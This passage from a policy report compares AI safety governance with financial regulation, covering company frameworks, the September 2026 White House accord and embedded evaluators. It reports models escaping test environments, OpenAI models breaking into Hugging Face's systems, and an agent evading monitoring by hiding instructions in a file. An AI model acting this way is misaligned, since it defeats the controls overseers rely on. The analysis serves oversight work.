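The median governance score was 20 per cent. A company that combined the best governance practices from the 12 frameworks would have scored 75 per cent. The gap was much smaller for risk analysis, where the best practices combined would have scored only 28 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could use governance methods from banks and airlines but have chosen not to, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis.

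Companies scored best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with nine of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They scored much worse on having people who could challenge that decision. Nine scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic came close to having one. Seven, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored well for its safety advisory group and for a board committee that can reverse decisions, but its leaders can also make decisions without the advisory group. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

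Plans for controlling a model that acts against its developers were even weaker, with a median of 6 per cent. The frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

These scores rate documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. A company would get no credit for an excellent risk officer if its framework did not mention her. A company could also score well and then ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. The scores also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a framework can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high.

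The scores also depend on the benchmark, which comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, worked on the study too. SaferAI had helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework. The researchers disclose this work and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they treated G42 generously. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

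Ratings that cover more than the framework rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead and explain that its framework makes more explicit commitments, whereas the other ratings also include things like safety research. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates DeepMind above Meta, and its December 2025 edition gave no company an overall grade above C+. A customer who wants to know how a company is run should probably read more than one of these ratings, but none of them can replace an auditor with access to the company's records.

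### Rules that companies write for themselves

If the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company takes on legal risk if its framework says "we will stop training if the model passes this threshold", but hardly any if it says "we may consider stopping". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used tentative wording like this for major steps such as pausing development. Most of the frameworks they assessed predate SB 53, so the finding does not show that the law caused the tentative wording, but the law gives companies little reason to become more specific.

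Companies can also rewrite a framework that has become inconvenient. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the final version said only that xAI "may" share unredacted publications with outside testers, and the company did not clearly justify the change.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further, though the company explained it at length. Its policy had publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version removed the promise to pause unilaterally and instead separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

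Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strongest security measures in its old policy.

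The argument about competition has some force, because if one careful company stops and three careless ones carry on, the dangerous model still gets built, perhaps only a few months later. But every leading developer can say this about the others, and a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing expensive. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made its promise in 2023. Regulators should therefore expect that a company may drop such a voluntary commitment around the time keeping it becomes expensive.

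The new rules make it easier to see when a company changes its safety framework. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The EU code requires a record of how and why the framework changed. It also requires the framework to remain "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office grounds to object if a revision falls behind what other companies do. SB 53 sets no comparable minimum, so a company could weaken its framework, explain why, and comply fully with the weaker version.

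A company's best-known promises may also differ from its legal duties. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document for complying with SB 53, its *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Dropping the pause from its voluntary policy two months later therefore did not necessarily change the text that California can enforce. As a signatory of the EU code, Anthropic also remains committed to proceeding only if it judges the risks acceptable. That commitment could still require a pause, but Anthropic would judge the risks by criteria it wrote itself.

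There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the first draft of the rules. They know their models better than any legislature, and a detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have covered the wrong tests by 2026. Their frameworks also gave lawmakers something to build on. These reasons support letting companies propose safeguards more than they support letting them decide how much risk everyone else must accept. In banking and aviation, firms design many of their own controls, but a supervisor can reject them. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a regulator to approve a framework before the company relies on it.

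According to Soares, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that a pause makes sense only if its rivals join in. A pause would bind these companies only if each accepted a condition for stopping that it could not later change on its own, and let someone else check whether that condition had been met.

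## Financial regulation: audited controls and named senior managers

Companies on American stock exchanges design many of their own financial controls, but they can't choose their own accounting rules. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an outside auditor tests the controls every year at most of the larger companies. In Britain, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager, and the regulator can fine that manager personally. Both systems have a longer record than any of the AI schemes.

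### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. A board committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so that executives do not choose who checks their accounts. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. The White House accord of September 2026 uses a similar layered design for AI.

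GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the two parts of Section 404 of the Act. Under 404(a), managers must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. Under 404(b), the auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. Congress has exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and many recently listed companies, from 404(b).

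### One control, from description to material weakness

Suppose the invented AI developer lists its shares on a stock exchange. It sells its chatbot to businesses, and its salespeople earn bonuses for contracts signed before the end of the year. To stop them from inflating the year's sales, the company writes a control. Before it records revenue from any contract above $500,000, an accountant outside the sales team must check when the service starts and whether the customer can still cancel, and then sign a form.

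The auditor first follows one contract from the customer's signature to the accounts and questions everyone who handles it. This helps her judge the control's design effectiveness. For example, the design would be bad if salespeople could promise a customer extra rights in an email that the accountant never sees.

To test operating effectiveness, she picks 25 of the year's 200 large contracts from the billing system and checks whether each has the form. Three do not. Under one of those three, the service does not start until January, so the company has recorded $4 million of revenue a year too early.

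She then has to decide how serious the flaw is. Auditors often start from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as the size of error that would matter to investors, which is $2 million for a company earning $40 million. A flaw is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that an error that large will get into the accounts and not be prevented or caught in time. This case is easy because the $4 million error is twice that size. But she could report a material weakness even if the company had recorded all three contracts correctly, because the same flaw could let a large error through next year.

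The company can correct the revenue before it publishes its accounts. But if it has not fixed the control by the end of the year, its managers cannot call their controls effective, and the auditor must publish an adverse opinion. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that the weaknesses companies disclosed often involved how they recorded revenue and usually came from spending too little on accounting controls.

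An auditor could test the company's safety sign-offs in much the same way. The main difference is that investors can read in the annual report about a material weakness in financial controls. If an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor found three releases without a signed form, the certifier would have to keep the finding confidential.

### How often the reports gave a warning

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts and that had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had said their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share reporting a weakness also fell over time.

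A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had reported material weaknesses in their controls beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted to weak controls when they restated. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness, then, 30 per cent gave warning before they restated. The remaining 211 companies may have had sound controls and made an error anyway, or may still not have admitted the problem.

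Incentives seem to explain part of this. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, or if they paid their auditor more for non-audit services. AI companies also pay their own auditors, so the second finding is a warning for AI assurance. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if the auditor had put in more effort, if they had recently changed auditor, or if they had new managers, who could blame the weakness on their predecessors.

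In the later study, after restating their accounts, companies that had reported their weaknesses were also more likely than those that had not to face class-action lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors. One explanation is that the earlier report proved that managers had known about the problem. An AI developer that admitted in writing that it could not reliably monitor its agents would create the same kind of evidence against itself.

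These figures probably make Section 404 look worse than it is. Both studies include only companies that restated incorrect accounts, so they miss cases where an auditor found a weak control and the company fixed it before any error reached the accounts. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies that never restate.

### Better accounts, at a price

In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) argued that the Act treats controls as if they were the goal. A company's accounts can be right or wrong whatever the strength of its controls. This is true, but it doesn't show whether strong controls make errors less likely. Coates (2025), who testified at the same hearing, had reviewed a decade of research on the Act with Suraj Srinivasan in 2014. They found that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act had caused the improvement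 was weak.

A GAO review of 100 companies that restated their accounts in 2022 and 2023 allows a rough comparison between companies exempt from 404(b) and those that needed an auditor's opinion. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59 per cent). With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Exempt companies also tend to be smaller, and small companies may have weaker controls whether or not an auditor tests them.

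The costs are easier to measure. In the year a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, and then generally levelled off. These figures exclude the staff time and software a company needs to test and document its own controls. The chief executive of Arcutis, a company that develops treatments for skin diseases, told Congress that it had spent $11 million on complying with 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. A small company could have spent that money on research. An audit of this size would be a very small expense for a frontier developer that spends billions on computing, though an audit of its models would need scarcer experts.

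### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB's inspectors re-examine some of each large firm's audits every year. Their most serious finding is that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on KPMG that such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rates below probably overstate how often auditors gather too little evidence.

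| Auditor | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |

The two next-largest firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). The rate for audits of brokerages, which the PCAOB inspects separately, was 66 per cent (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

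The fall to 8 per cent may overstate how much the largest firms improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation had only a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing a drop this large from 2024. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of that body's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The article suggests that the inspector may have become laxer. It calls this speculative, but notes that the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement and none for this one. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases against auditors also fell, from 51 to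 37 in 2025.

An investor therefore can't tell from the 8 per cent figure alone whether the audits got better or the inspections got easier. The same doubt could arise wherever a government inspects AI auditors, especially if it also wants its AI companies to grow quickly.

### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British authorities found it hard to punish senior bankers, partly because committees had made the decisions and no individual was clearly responsible for them. Under the new regime, each senior manager therefore has a statement of their responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map showing how all the responsibilities fit together. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge.

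To find that manager at fault, the regulator must also show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Senior managers therefore keep records of what they delegated, what reports they received and what questions they asked. These records help investigators, but managers also write them to protect themselves. A file of monthly risk reports is weak evidence of reasonable steps if the manager did nothing about the problems they described.

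There have been few enforcement cases. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A 2023 case is more relevant to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many then lost access to their accounts. The supplier, a company in the same group as TSB, had confirmed its own readiness in writing, but the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB got enough assurance of this. A bank manager who relies on an AI developer's own safety report could be in a similar position.

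It is hard to know how much the regime has changed behaviour. The small number of cases could mean that managers are more careful, or that regulators struggle to prove what was reasonable. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But these firms were answering their own supervisor, and a survey of opinions doesn't measure conduct. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) reports that respondents valued direct accountability but complained of unnecessary costs. The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability strong, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

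### Why there is no senior manager for AI

According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, considered three options: requiring firms to give one senior manager responsibility for AI, adding AI to existing managers' statements, or issuing guidance. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises 54 responses to an earlier discussion paper. Respondents said that existing arrangements were enough, but many of them were banks or industry bodies, which had an interest in avoiding a new duty.

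The regulators later told Members of Parliament that a dedicated role was unnecessary. The duty would probably fall on whoever holds the chief operations function, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), banks also make a senior manager responsible for model risk management, including for AI models.

A good reason to avoid a separate role for AI is that it could give other managers someone to blame. The invented bank's head of lending already answers for its loans, whoever or whatever decides on them. If the bank appointed a head of AI, he could say she was responsible when the loan-screening model wrongly rejected people. But the current approach can still leave a task with no one responsible for it. The head of lending may think that the operations chief is watching for errors in the model, while she thinks her job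 is only to keep it running. Their statements of responsibilities need to specify in advance who watches for errors.

Parliament's Treasury Committee was not satisfied. In January 2026 it called for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI (Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026)). In July, the FCA published a review by Sheldon Mills on AI in retail finance. It describes five levels of autonomy, which Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, summarise:

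| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Directs the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Plans and acts with the AI |
| Consultant | Leads the work | Gives guidance |
| Approver | Prepares the work | Signs off key steps |
| Observer | Carries out approved actions | Monitors |

The FCA's *Mills Review* concludes that the senior managers regime works well at the first three levels and comes under strain at the last two. When an AI system acts with little human input and its behaviour drifts over time, it becomes harder to say which manager was responsible or what steps would have been reasonable. The review suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and after launch, but it doesn't recommend a new senior role.

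The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)) to help firms apply existing rules (LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026)). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when using AI agents (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). Managers still have to work out how much supervision of an agent is enough.

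Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, think a firm is unlikely to satisfy the regime just by saying that a human is in the loop. They advise firms to document what that person is expected to do, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem, and to keep testing the system after launch.

The invented bank would do badly by this standard. If its head of lending were a senior manager under the regime, an investigator could ask why he gave the loan officers so little time for each application, and why the bank kept too few underwriters to assess loans without the model. The deactivation manual that earned the bank a "yes" on the AI Verify checklist could count against him, because it shows he knew the bank depended on the model.

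### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Sarbanes-Oxley audits work as well as they do partly because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like. Accounting standards define when a company can record revenue, and an auditor can ask a customer whether it signed the contract. Some items still need judgement, such as estimates of how many borrowers will fail to repay. But if the accounts are badly wrong, the company eventually runs short of cash or somebody discovers the error. Rice and Weber could calculate their 32.4 per cent only because restatements later showed which companies' accounts had been wrong.

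There is no comparable standard for dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Developers disagree about which abilities are too dangerous and how much testing is enough, and have no equivalent of the 5 per cent of profit threshold to separate a serious flaw from a minor one. Stelling and colleagues thought developers could borrow governance methods from banks, but finance has no ready-made test for whether an AI model is safe.

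Auditors have long experience with people who lie to them. Their main defence is evidence that the liar does not control, such as a letter directly from the company's bank. AI auditors can similarly use access limits and logs that the model cannot edit. These can show what a model did, but no outside party can confirm what it would do if it thought nobody was watching.

Finance can also tolerate more mistakes. If a company overstates its revenue, it can correct the figure two years later and compensate investors, although some will have lost money. A developer that loses control of a very capable model may have no second chance. Since there are only a few frontier developers, researchers cannot wait for hundreds of failures to learn which controls work, as they could with financial restatements.

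The British approach may transfer more easily, because a regulator can name a responsible manager without first agreeing on how to test a model. The regulator would still need some idea of which steps count as reasonable. In the TSB case, the PRA could draw on established expectations about how a bank should supervise its suppliers. Practices for controlling a model that might hide what it can do are much less established, so a manager could argue that matching other developers' precautions was reasonable, even if none of them was doing enough. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum steps in advance, such as independent testing before a developer uses a powerful model internally, and updating them as researchers learn more.

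## The White House accord of September 2026: four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed a short document on how the companies would control their most advanced AI models. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new name for AI.

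The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both have published safety frameworks. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, a danger the accord addresses directly. Its layers are much like those of Sarbanes-Oxley, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no law requires them. Trump called the accord morally binding, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

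### What the companies promised

Each company committed to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the ends their developers intended) during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
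2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside examiner.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

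Suppose the invented developer has software that cuts off any AI agent that tries to reach the internet from a test environment. The internal team compares the software's records with the log of all 300 tests that year and finds that engineers switched the software off for six of them because it slowed their work. An outside auditor who examined a random 50 of the 300 tests would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all six, so it helps that the committee hears from both.

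The first layer covers training, which the company's old sign-off rule did not, so it also applies to models that customers never see. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to such models.

The phrase "operating as intended" is a weakness because the company decides what it intended. The auditor could report that the software blocked every direct connection, as designed, even if an agent could still get out by hiding instructions in a file that another program later opened. She would have confirmed operating effectiveness without considering design effectiveness. A good auditor would raise the gap anyway, but the accord does not clearly require her to look for it.

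The second layer also combines two jobs. If the internal team both fixes the monitoring software and reports on whether it works, it is checking its own repairs. Under the three lines model, the company would give these jobs to different people.

### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five deadlines that the White House then published. The White House listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

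| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

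A company could meet all five deadlines by appointing some staff, signing a contract, publishing a plan, approving a document and holding a meeting. None of them requires anyone to have tested a control. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards are. If the committee meets on the last permitted day, it may be reviewing standards that the company approved the same day. It could judge whether they look sensible, but it would need several months of records to know whether people follow them.

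The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord itself, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. These are different jobs, because an auditor who monitored a company's models every day would become part of its controls, and someone else would then have to check her work. The statement may be loosely worded, but the companies should settle the auditor's role before they sign the contracts.

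### What nobody has settled

The biggest gap is the standard for the audit. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company can apparently write its own. One company might require its monitoring software to run during every test, and another only during tests that engineers consider risky. Both could pass their audits, and a customer could not tell from the results which company was safer. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, but have set no deadline for finishing them.

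Stan notes that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor must finish in time for the company's annual report, so managers cannot put off an embarrassing finding for long. Under the accord, a company could hire its auditor in December and still be waiting for the findings a year later.

The companies have not promised to publish what the auditors find. The accord's stated aim is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended, but the auditors' reports go to the board committee. Companies have good reason to keep parts of the reports secret, since a detailed account of a gap in the monitoring software would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. But they could publish the scope of the audit, the auditor's overall opinion and the number of serious problems still unresolved without revealing much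 that an attacker could use.

The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Other laws might still apply, however. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk. Duball notes that Trump did not include the FTC in his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. California law may offer a stronger means of enforcement. If a large developer includes the four layers in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow them, which also gives cautious companies a reason to leave them out.

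Finally, the accord gives no one explicit power to stop a release. Even if the internal team, the auditor and the committee all know that a model is unsafe, the chief executive can still launch it. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not specify how soon the company must fix them, or whether it must do so before releasing the model.

### What a board committee can do when founders control the votes

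Suppose the invented company's committee learns about the six tests and asks for the monitoring software to stay on. The chief executive agrees to have the software made faster, but this will take three months, and he wants to keep testing with it off until then. The committee can stop him only if the board has given it that power. For example, the board could resolve in advance that no test may run with the software off unless the committee agrees. Without such a rule, the committee can only take the dispute to the full board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

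That last resort is much weaker if the chief executive also controls the votes that elect the board. Under American company law, directors run the company but shareholders elect them, so a founder with most of the votes can normally replace directors who oppose him. Directors may depend on him for their seats even if they are independent in the usual sense, meaning that they do not work for the company or do significant business with it.

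At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, the chair and chief executive, has long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He signed the accord for Meta, and he could vote out the members of the committee that is supposed to oversee how Meta carries it out. Even if he never does, his power to remove them gives them a reason to avoid confronting him.

The accord has no equivalent of the protections that Meta, then called Facebook, accepted in its $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019. The FTC's order required an independent privacy committee whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss alone, because removing them took a supermajority. He also had to certify compliance personally, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. An outside assessor had to gather facts and run tests independently and could not rely mainly on what managers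 said. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order, citing gaps that the assessor had found, which Meta disputed. The committee had not prevented those gaps, but the assessor's findings had reached a regulator that could act on them.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described a different arrangement, with two centres of power, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

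A safety committee at Anthropic could therefore be in a stronger position than one at Meta. If its members came from the directors whom the trust elects, the founders could not use their special share to elect replacements. The trustees also own no shares that would gain value from an early launch. But the trust's power can be amended, so the committee's protection depends on how strict the rules for amending it are. The trust also has to be willing to use that power. Electing new directors is a slow way to settle a dispute about a model due out within days, so the board would still need to give the committee authority in advance to stop a release.

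The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing their special vote. This would reduce their personal gain from moving quickly. It would also mean that seven people with a fairly small financial stake could outvote everyone else on most questions, including investors who thought the company was taking too much risk. Public shareholders have almost no control, so they could do little to help a committee that lost an argument with the founders.

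### The case for the accord

Trump argues for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex, which makes it hard for outsiders to "get into" them. He is partly right. The engineers who built a model usually know more about its weaknesses than an inspector who arrives after it is finished, and the first two layers use that knowledge. But his argument is weaker than he suggests, because the accord he signed also relies on an outside examiner.

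A better argument for the accord is its speed. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force. The companies agreed to dates for the accord about nine weeks after signing it, whereas the EU's standard on human oversight is still a draft more than two years after the AI Act entered into force. If the realistic alternative in September was no federal measure, even a vague promise to hire an auditor was an improvement.

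The accord could also prepare the way for a law. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to write the four steps into laws or regulations. Lawmakers would find it easier to require an annual audit if auditors had already done a few and learned what access they needed. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Those two views lead to different policies, because calling the accord a start implies that more should follow, and Sacks did not call for anything further.

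*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary standards to regulation. Londono described the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The case for slowing down, and for liability

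Some critics think the accord addresses the wrong problem. In the weeks before the meeting, leaders of several AI companies had suggested slowing frontier development, but the accord contains no commitment on pace. A company that feared losing to a rival could comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would be far harder to reach than the accord, but it would address the competition that leads companies to shorten their checks.

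In the Brookings Institution article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The deadlines announced two months later did not change this, because each company can still write its own minimum standards.

Others want the companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks requires robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. He argued that the public bears the costs of the companies' unsafe decisions. If the invented company saves $2 million by testing without its monitoring software, and an escaped agent does $50 million of damage to other businesses, the company still comes out $2 million ahead unless it has to compensate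 them. Liability would give it a financial reason to use the software even if no one on the board objected to testing without it.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in California after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They rely on a state law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the models acted autonomously. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents. But liability applies after the damage is done, and no company could compensate everyone for a catastrophe.

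The accord and liability could support each other, because a committee's files would show what directors knew and when. But directors who remember the lawsuits over reported weaknesses in financial controls may prefer to hear an auditor's worst findings by phone, so that there is no written record. A law could weaken this incentive by treating companies more leniently if they promptly report a failure and fix it. Under a similar scheme in American aviation, pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

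## Outside examiners: how much access checking needs

The White House accord requires each signatory to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but it does not specify what that examiner may see or publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to settle this in private agreements. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to host embedded evaluators, people who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems but answer to another organisation. The companies' terms differ a lot.

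### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy in use and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether the head of safety could have stopped its release.

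METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's work on different terms. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing.

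Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but can still require some redactions.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access too. But the agreements OpenAI announced in November give each of four organisations a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the agreements at length.

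| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the models, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some researchers |
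| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during that run, its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

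Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

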